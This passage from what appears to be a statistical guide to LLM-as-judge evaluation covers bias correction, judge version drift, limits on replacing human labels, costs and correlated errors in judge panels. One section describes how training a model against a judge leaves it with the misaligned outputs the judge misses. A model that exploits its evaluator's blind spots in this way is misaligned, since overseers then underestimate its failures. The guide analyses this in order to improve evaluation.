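A judge can estimate the difference between two models accurately even when its estimate of each model's accuracy is far off. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw rates put the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The raw difference was almost exactly right only because both estimates happened to be about 39 points too high.

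The diagnostics also can't reveal that one model's test outputs differ from its calibration outputs, because they use only the calibration set. To compute the difference in J, the team has to label outputs from both models, and it can then use those labels to correct each model separately. Shared calibration saves labels only in later evaluations, and only if the error rates turn out to be stable and stay that way.

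### Can a team remove a known bias without human labels?

If the trouble is that the judge likes long answers, it seems natural to estimate how much it likes them and subtract that. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's comparisons can't supply the estimate. In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on

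difference in quality + bias × difference in length

Suppose a model predicts a judge's preferences from each answer's quality plus a bias for each word. Raising the quality of every answer by a fixed amount per word, and lowering the bias by the same amount, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A judge that rewards padding would therefore produce the same data as one that correctly prefers longer answers because they are better.

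The researchers checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. The model fitted equally well whatever bias they assumed, once they re-estimated the qualities, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Statistical packages still return an estimate of the bias, but only because the analyst has assumed, usually without saying so, that quality is unrelated to length.

Whether the correction helps depends on that assumption. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately made to look attractive. On one such subset, adjusting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, though Xu and colleagues used those labels to fit the adjustment. On SummEval, the set of rated summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores. When the effect of length was removed, the share of the best summaries that the judge's ranking recovered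 fell from 0.52 to 0.43. This result covers only 20 articles, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On a second dataset, Nectar, the share fell less, from 0.58 to 0.52, but the reference rankings came from GPT-4, which may itself favour detail.

Xu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to show the judge a terse and a wordy version of the same content. If the extra words add nothing, the two versions are equal in quality, so any preference between them is bias. The second is to collect some trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this check in 60 test sets. However, with 40 comparisons, only 59% of the helpful corrections passed.

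A correction based on a confusion matrix doesn't depend on why the judge errs, so this problem doesn't affect it. But for the same reason, a confusion matrix from one set of outputs can't be used to predict how the judge's error rates will change when answers get longer.

### Optimising against the judge

Developers often use a judge to train a model or to choose among its outputs, then use the same judge to measure the result. This changes the judge's error rates even if the judge stays the same. Suppose training removes 90% of the misaligned outputs that the judge in the worked example catches and none of those it misses. The true rate falls from 5% to 0.95%, but the judge now catches fewer than half of the misaligned outputs that remain. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimate of about 0.5%, about half the true rate.

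Selection can have an even stronger effect. If the developer discards every flagged output, the judge will flag none of the rest (assuming it repeats its verdicts), and the corrected rate will be −10%, even though the remaining outputs still include the ones the judge missed.

Direct evidence on how fast optimisation exploits the errors of language-model judges is mixed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, cite several studies in which optimisation exploited an imperfect score, but found no clear sign of it in their own small test. Over six rounds of revising research proposals, a loop that used the judge gained only 0.06 more than a generic revision control, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.30 on 20 paired proposals. That makes a large effect unlikely in six rounds of revision without memory between calls. The experiment does not cover training a model on thousands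 of the judge's verdicts, which applies far more optimisation pressure.

### New versions of the judge

Zhang and Yang's main experiment replaced the judge and kept everything else fixed. They gave the same research proposals to an older and a newer version of three open-weight judges and looked at which proposals each version placed in its top 30%:

| Judge | Average score with the new version | Share of the top 30% that changed |
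|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 standard deviations | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, since two runs of the same version also disagree. The version change added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points respectively. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the scores didn't cluster this way on code reviews. A team that tracked only the average score would have seen a moderately more lenient judge and missed the clustering.

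Essay scoring also changes between model versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions and found that severity shifted in all five and agreement with human scores clearly changed in four. Weighted kappa rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. A newer version is therefore not reliably stricter, more lenient or more accurate.

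A provider can update the judge model without announcing it or changing its name. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. A change in the product can't affect those outputs, so if the scores move by more than noise would explain, the judge has changed.

Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 items, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled outputs and one re-scored after every five items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled outputs and one re-scored after every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The test has to allow for repeated looks at the data, because an ordinary significance test, repeated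 after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Li deliberately switched between two differently named models, so the experiment doesn't show how often providers make silent changes or how large they are.

### When to relabel

A change of judge is easier to handle than a change in the outputs, because people's labels for the old outputs are still valid. As Fiedler notes, the team can run the new judge on the existing calibration set and recalculate the correction.

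| What changed | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's version, prompt or settings | Run the new judge on the old labelled outputs and recompute its error rates |
| The model, its system prompt or the kind of questions users ask | Label a fresh random sample of the new outputs |
| The model was trained, or its outputs chosen, with the judge's help | Label a fresh random sample drawn afterwards, including outputs the judge passed |
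| The labelling rule | Relabel the calibration set under the new rule |

The team can't reuse the old labels if it used them to rewrite the judge's prompt. Zhang and Yang also suggest checking first for a collapse in the judge's scores, and they propose not deploying a judge that gives more than half of the items the same score. They chose this threshold by convention, and it makes sense only for ratings, because when verdicts are yes or no, one answer will nearly always cover more than half of the items.

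Teams can't relabel every week, so they can use a small fresh sample to detect some changes in the judge's error rates. In the worked example, labelling 100 random outputs would give the team about a 75% chance of detecting a doubling of the judge's false-alarm rate, at the 5% significance level. Only about five of those outputs would be misaligned, too few to measure sensitivity well. A fall in sensitivity is the main danger after training against the judge. To detect it, the team would need many more labels, or a sample enriched with prompts known to provoke the behaviour.

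## How many human labels can a judge replace?

All the corrections need human labels, and changing the outputs usually requires new labels. A judge is therefore worth using only if the labels and its verdicts together give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. The effective number of labels measures this gain. It is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

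### The effective-label formula

When PPI++ gives the judge its best weight, the variance of the estimate is

variance of human labels × [(1 − ρ²) / labels + ρ² / total]

where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human scores, and the total counts labelled and unlabelled outputs together. Without a judge, the variance is the variance of human labels divided by the number of labels. Setting the two equal gives a formula that Arawjo recommends for planning a study and credits to Broska and colleagues:

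effective number of labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / total)]

In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.30 and the judge scores 4,400 outputs (400 labelled outputs and 4,000 in the test set). Combined with the judge's verdicts, the 400 human labels are about as informative as 550 human labels alone, so the verdicts replace about 150 human labels.

More verdicts would hardly help. The judge's verdicts predict a share ρ² of the variation in human labels, and extra verdicts reduce only the uncertainty from that share. The rest can be reduced only by labelling more outputs. With 400 unlabelled outputs, the 400 labels would act like 471. With 4,000 they act like 552, with 40,000 they would act like 571, and with an unlimited number they would act like 574. The ceiling is the number of labels divided by (1 − ρ²):

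| ρ² | 400 labels with 4,000 unlabelled outputs act like | Ceiling with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 440 | 444 |
| 0.2 | 489 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 550 | 571 |
| 0.4 | 629 | 667 |
| 0.5 | 733 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 880 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,467 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,200 | 4,000 |

The gain is small until ρ² is quite high, then grows quickly. With a correlation of 0.5, ρ² is only 0.25, so the judge can increase the effective number of human labels by at most a third.

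Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a better correction can't raise the ceiling on how many human labels a judge's yes-or-no verdicts can replace. They express the probability of the observed labels and verdicts in terms of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Cramér-Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have. This bound equals the variance of PPI++ at its best weight. A team can do better only by adding information, such as reliable limits on the judge's error rates, or by selecting outputs to label more carefully instead of sampling them at random.

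High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose 5% of outputs are misaligned and a judge flags 5% of outputs at random. It agrees with people on 90.5% of outputs, and its raw rate is right on average, but its correlation with the human labels is zero. The team doesn't know that the raw rate is unbiased, and checking this takes as many human labels as measuring the true rate directly.

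### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The result assumes that

- human scores and judge verdicts are both yes or no;
- people label a simple random sample of the outputs;
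- the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but on no more than the share that people mark correct.

The last assumption compares the judge's accuracy at grading with the model's accuracy at the task. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, the assumption holds for any judge that agrees with people between 50% and 90% of the time.

A judge can at most double the value of the human labels if it makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging. This limit also covers safety evaluations, where "correct" means that the output is safe. In the worked example, 5% of outputs are misaligned and the judge errs on 8%, so the limit applies even if the judge is a much more capable model. It also applies to a judge that agrees with people on 99% of outputs if the behaviour being measured occurs in 1% of outputs or fewer.

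If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, to a factor of 4 with half as many mistakes and 10 with a fifth as many. The actual gain can be much smaller. If the judge in the worked example had a specificity of 0.99, it would err on 1.5% of outputs, or 0.3 mistakes per misaligned output, so the limit would be 6.7. But its ρ² would be 0.73, so the 400 labels would be equivalent to about 1,190, roughly three times as many.

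### How the proof works

Since the ceiling is 1/(1 − ρ²), Dorner and colleagues only have to show that ρ² can't exceed one half. They write ρ² in terms of the judge's agreement, its specificity and the gap between the model's score and the judge's agreement, then maximise over each in turn.

1. For a fixed agreement and gap, ρ² is highest when specificity is either 0 or 1. The only turning point in between is a minimum, where ρ² is zero.
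2. If specificity is 0, ρ² is at most 1/9.
3. If specificity is 1 and the gap is a turning point of ρ², ρ² is at most 1/4.
4. If specificity is 1 and the gap shrinks to zero, ρ² approaches (2 × agreement − 1) / (2 × agreement). This rises towards one half as the agreement approaches 100%.

An example of the last case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects 10 correct ones, so it makes as many mistakes as the model. All 80 answers it accepts are correct, so people need not check them. Only half of the 20 rejected answers are correct, so a rejection doesn't show whether an answer is right or wrong. The judge reduces the variance from 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09, to 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05, which is a 44% reduction. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the reduction approaches 50%.

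Suppose a judge with two possible answers grades a strictly better model, one that is right whenever the judge is right. When the model is wrong, the judge is also wrong and has the same answer, so it accepts the model's answer. The judge's specificity is therefore 0. In this case, the human labels can be worth at most 12.5% more, a much tighter limit than a factor of two.

### The experiments

On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key and calculated the ceiling from the resulting correlation. The ceiling stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was often well below two, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts came close to doubling the labels for some of the six models but never did. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,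 the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

A judge that reports a probability gives more information than one that gives only a yes or no. On MMLU, using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities improved on using its binary verdicts for every model evaluated. The saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a version of the limit for such scores, but only for PPI++, not for every unbiased method.

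They also calculated the factor separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger on some. When GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and one with Llama.

These factors assume the ideal case of unlimited judge verdicts. The judges are also old, but greater capability alone doesn't exempt newer ones from the limit, because the models they evaluate improve too.

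The limit doesn't apply when the team uses the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs to label. In the earlier design, with 200 flagged and 200 passed outputs, the 400 labels give about the same precision as 1,100 labels on randomly chosen outputs. That figure comes from the usual variance formula, which is unreliable with so few misses.

### Reference answers, rubrics and tools

Grading can be much easier than doing the task. A judge with a reference solution only has to compare two answers, and a judge that can run a program's tests doesn't have to work out whether the code is correct. Either can make far fewer mistakes than the model it grades, so the factor-of-two limit need not apply. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a specialised judge trained on plentiful data could also exceed the limit. The judges they tested on MMLU and TruthfulQA had none of these advantages.

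How much the help is worth depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a judge without a reference is right on 85% of both correct and incorrect answers, and a reference raises this to 98%:

| Model's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Judge mistakes per model mistake | Most that 400 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 538 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.2 | 2,093 |
| 98% | 98% | 1 | 769 |

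The reference greatly increases the value of the labels for the first model. For a better model, the same judge with the same reference again increases their value by at most a factor of two, because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model.

A rubric helps if the judge and the labellers were applying different rules, but it can't correct accidental errors in the human labels, which also lower ρ². If labellers are 95% accurate and 5% of outputs are misaligned, even a judge that is always right has a ρ² of only 0.45 with a single labeller's verdicts, so it can't double the value of those labels.

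A team can check whether its judge meets the condition by counting the judge's mistakes in the calibration set and comparing that count with the number of outputs that people marked as failures.

### Why the Rogan-Gladen correction can do worse than human labels alone

Lee and colleagues asked when a fixed number of labels gives a more precise estimate if the team uses them to correct a judge than if it simply averages them. They used the Rogan-Gladen correction and assumed unlimited verdicts. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction wins only within a range of true rates:

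| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the correction beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

They then estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to be the better method, though Claude Opus 4.6 and other strong judges came closer than the rest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions where judging was easier.

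This doesn't contradict the guarantee that PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone in large samples, because Rogan-Gladen gives the judge a weight of 1/J however poor it is. With unlimited verdicts and a random calibration set, the two methods multiply the number of labels by

PPI++: 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Rogan-Gladen: 1 / (1 − ρ²) − 1

Rogan-Gladen is therefore always worth fewer human labels than PPI++, by the size of the calibration set. When ρ² is one half, Rogan-Gladen is as precise as using the human labels without a judge, while PPI++ doubles their value. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues' result implies that ρ² was below one half for all seven judges. PPI++ could still have reduced the number of human labels needed, but by less than half.

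For the judge in the worked example, with 400 random labels and the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, the ceilings are:

| True rate | ρ² | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 437 | 37 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 574 | 174 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 966 | 566 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1,229 | 829 |

A judge that triples the effective number of human labels when half the outputs are positive adds almost nothing when 1% are. A team therefore can't use ρ² from a balanced validation set to plan a study of rare behaviour.

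### How good does a judge need to be?

Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. These thresholds come from simulated significance tests. For a given number of human labels, Arawjo measured how often a corrected test detected a real difference, then calculated how many labels a human-only test would need to detect it equally often. The simulations used 1,000 judged items and varied the number of labels, the size of the difference and the pattern of judge errors. They covered yes-or-no verdicts, five-point ratings and continuous scores.

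At a ρ² of 0.4, the judge multiplied the value of the labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 at the low end. At 0.6, the factor was about 2.3. At 0.2, the least favourable combination gave only 1.06, too little to justify building a judge. Arawjo equates a ρ² of 0.4 with a kappa of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 with a kappa of about 0.43, but it is safer to calculate ρ² directly. The judge in the worked example falls between these two levels, with a kappa of 0.49 and a ρ² of 0.30.

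For t-tests and averages, the appropriate correlation is the ordinary linear correlation. For the Wilcoxon and Mann-Whitney tests, Arawjo found that the rank correlation predicts the gain well for small and moderate differences but overstates it for large ones.

When comparing two models, the weights that best estimate each model's own rate may not best estimate the difference between them. Dorner and colleagues show how to choose the two weights together. With many models, though, this makes each model's estimated score change from one comparison to the next, and the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking.

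The thresholds are rough guides, because a small gain may be worthwhile if the judge already exists and labels are very expensive. A small calibration set also can't reliably show which side of a threshold a judge is on. With 30 labels and an estimated ρ² of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.65, assuming roughly normal scores.

### When does a judge save money?

Choi and colleagues add prices to the comparison. They work out the cheapest mix of labels and verdicts for a given precision and compare its cost with that of human labels alone. For a Rogan-Gladen correction, the judge saves money only if

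(√A + √(price ratio × D))² < true rate × (1 − true rate)

The price ratio is the price of one verdict divided by the price of one label. A measures the uncertainty from estimating the judge's error rates, and D the uncertainty from estimating its raw rate:

A = [true rate × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)) + (1 − true rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))]² / J²

D = raw judge rate × (1 − raw judge rate) / J²

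The condition doesn't depend on the desired precision, because a tighter margin raises both costs in the same proportion. If A alone exceeds the right-hand side, the judge doesn't save money even when its verdicts are free. In the worked example, A is 0.109 and the right-hand side is 0.0475, so using the judge with Rogan-Gladen never saves money.

Choi and colleagues had eight models grade each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and graded model. The judge could save human labels in only six pairs. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 grading Llama 3.1 8B, each human label used with the judge was worth 1.45 labels used without it. Claude Sonnet 5 grading GPT-5.5 had 84% agreement, not far below the best pair's 89%, but each human label used with the judge was worth only a quarter of a label used without it. At October 2026 API prices, the human label price above which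 the judge saved money was $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, the judge could not save labels in any of the 56 pairs.

Those figures are optimistic for Rogan-Gladen, because they assume the team can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label without paying to find them. But they are pessimistic about judges in general, since PPI++ makes better use of the same labels. Applying the same cost calculation to the variance of PPI++ gives a simpler condition:

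√(1 − ρ²) + √(price ratio × ρ²) < 1

With a ρ² of 0.30, the judge saves money if a verdict costs less than about 9% of a human label. The cheapest design then has

total outputs / labelled outputs = √[ρ² / ((1 − ρ²) × price ratio)]

Suppose a verdict costs $0.01. The team in the worked example pays for 400 labels and 4,400 verdicts, and would need 552 labels to get the same precision without the judge:

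| Assumed price of a human label | Labels and judge | Human labels alone | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $84 | $55 | −$29 |
| $2 | $844 | $1,104 | $260 |
| $50 | $20,044 | $27,600 | $7,556 |

At $2 a label, the cheapest design has about nine outputs for every labelled one, close to the eleven in the example. For a margin of error of one percentage point, the team would need about 1,825 labels without the judge, at a cost of $3,650. With the judge, it would need about 1,330 labels and 12,400 verdicts, at a cost of about $2,790.

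These costs leave out the work of building the judge. A tuning set of 100 labels would cost $200, most of the $260 saved in the smaller study, and writing the prompt would add to that cost. Improving the judge can be a better investment than running it more often. If its specificity were 0.99, a study without a judge would need about 1,190 labels, costing $2,380, to match the $844 design.

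## Does a panel of judges measure better than one?

A team that can't afford more human labels can still collect more verdicts from models. It can run the same judge several times on each output, or combine verdicts from a group of different models, called a panel or jury. Repeated runs reduce the random variation in one judge's verdicts. A panel is also meant to cancel the biases of individual models, but this works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

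### Running one judge several times

Suppose a judge flags a borderline output in 60% of runs. A majority vote of five runs will flag it 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 runs about 85% of the time. Repetition makes the result more predictable by moving it towards the judge's usual verdict. If the output is fine, the majority vote is wrong more often than a single run.

Averaging a judge's repeated runs, so that three flags out of five count as 0.6, reduces the scatter around the expected raw rate but doesn't change that rate. Highly repeatable judges, like two that Norman and colleagues tested, have little scatter to reduce.

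### The Condorcet argument

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

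Judges are independent if, given an output's correct label, one judge being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is still right only 80% of the time. Each judge must also be right more than half the time on good outputs and on bad outputs separately, which is easy to overlook when one kind is much more common. A judge can be right on 90% of all outputs but catch only a quarter of the bad ones, and a majority of such judges, if independent, will catch even fewer.

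### The original case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, popularised panels of language models. At the time most researchers used GPT-4 as their judge. The alternative they proposed was a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, they compared each judge's verdicts with human labels, using Cohen's kappa:

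| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time and cost about a seventh as much. However, the best panel member also beat GPT-4 every time, and the panel barely improved on that member. The prompt was partly responsible for GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

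The panel had a clearer advantage in consistency. On questions that required several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores each judge gave different models with the human scores. The standard deviation of the differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On one of the two question sets, each judge scored its own answers most generously, and pooling judges from three model families dilutes this bias.

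### The effective number of judges

A simple formula shows how much shared mistakes cost. Count a judge's error on an output as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose each of k judges has the same error variance v, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[k × v + k(k − 1) × r × v] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

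The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

When correlations differ between pairs of judges, r is the mean correlation. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they sample people from the same neighbourhood, who tend to give similar answers.

| Mean error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
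|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A panel is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, where r is the correlation between its judges, so at a correlation of 0.4 a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The formula covers only the noise in the average. It doesn't account for bias the judges share or predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

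### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these three tests had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. A fourth test, RewardBench, asked which of two chatbot answers was better. Each test had 1,000 items.

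| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates as the real judges but erred independently was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. All nine real judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If the judges had erred independently, more than 99.9% would have been correct.

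Three features of the study make panels look worse than they might in ordinary use. The first is that Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. At least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. When some items are much harder than others, judges tend to make errors on the same items even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels independently at random from the 100 for each item. These panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations were 0.33 to 0.39 on the same tests, so ambiguity explains part of the correlation but not most of it. On the 179 clearer items, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

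The correlation between judges' errors also rises when annotators split almost evenly and the slightly more popular label is treated as correct, because every judge that chose the other label is then marked wrong. All nine judges were marked wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

A team needs labels to identify the best judge. That was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a good record on one task may not carry over to another. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so a team without labels that picked one at random would expect to do 4.5 points worse than the panel. A panel protects against choosing a bad judge, but a team with enough labelled outputs to compare its judges may do better with one of them.

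### Do better or more varied models help?

Using more accurate models does not seem to make errors more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

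This matters for judging because a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers as the answer key, the measured accuracy was too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones. A panel has the same problem if its members would give the same wrong answer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer judges. Its main panel of ten judges used five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate on RewardBench, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

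Errors in the answer key could account for some of that. Suppose judges err independently on 5% of items, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Every judge that answers the mislabeled items correctly is marked wrong, which by itself produces a correlation of 0.33 between the judges' measured errors. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they did this for the weaker panel, whose members made so many mistakes of their own that label errors hardly mattered.

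Other ways of adding variety had mixed results:

- Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random, left Kohli's panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.
- Training the same model twice with different random seeds gave judges whose errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.
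- Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench. Yet the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

Adding many more judges also had little effect. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three language tests as Kohli and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective judges. They argue that this count depends on treating one label as correct. They also estimated how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the full spread of human labels as well as the panel did. This measure is better if the team wants to know how divided people are, but the result was still only 2.3 to 3.8 people.

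Li and colleagues also searched for better panels of five or seven judges. They started with the most accurate judges and, where some made the same mistakes, replaced one or two of them with less accurate models. This raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Because they chose and scored the panels on the same items, some of that small gain may be luck.

### Rules for combining verdicts

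Once several judges have graded an output, the team needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one. The choice can matter more than the number of judges. The table applies some simple rules to three judges with the same error rates as the judge in the worked example, assuming that they err independently and that 5% of outputs are misaligned:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Expected raw rate |
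|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Mean (share of judges that flag) | 90% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Majority | 97% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Flag if any judge flags | 99.9% | 22% | 25.8% |
| Flag only if all judges flag | 73% | 0.05% | 3.7% |

Averaging judges with the same error rates doesn't change the expected raw rate, however independent the judges are. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one judge makes. If all three judges made identical mistakes, every rule would give 12.0%. If they shared 20 of the 30 false alarms and made the others separately, a majority vote would give about 10%.

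A veto rule lets a minority of judges reject an output. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which tests panels on model-written database queries, a query passes only if every judge accepts it. A veto makes sense when accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one, but the table shows how badly it can distort a measured rate.

A weighted vote gives more influence to more accurate judges. If errors are independent and each judge is equally accurate on positives and negatives, the best weight is log[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)], so a judge with 90% accuracy counts about 2.6 times as much as one with 70%. The team needs labels to estimate these accuracies.

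The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates the judges' error rates without any labels:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as its provisional label.
2. Use these labels to estimate the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. From those estimates, calculate the probability that each output is positive, given the verdicts it received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional labels, until the estimates stop changing.

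Step 3 assumes that the judges err independently. In the worked example, a flag from one judge means a 37.5% chance that the output is misaligned. Flags from three independent judges with the same error rates would raise this to 98.7%. If the three always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 37.5%. Step 2 makes shared mistakes more harmful, because a judge that correctly disagrees with them appears inaccurate and loses influence.

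In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene was 1.3 points less accurate than a majority vote on MNLI, 0.8 points more accurate on AlphaNLI and about as accurate on the other two datasets. Weighting judges by accuracy changed the result by at most 0.2 points. Another method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

Hossain and colleagues also designed two rules that discount support from judges with shared weaknesses. One rule helped when they deliberately introduced the kind of error it was designed for. But neither rule did better than a simple majority vote on eight sets of factual claims with human labels.

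### When most judges miss the same failures

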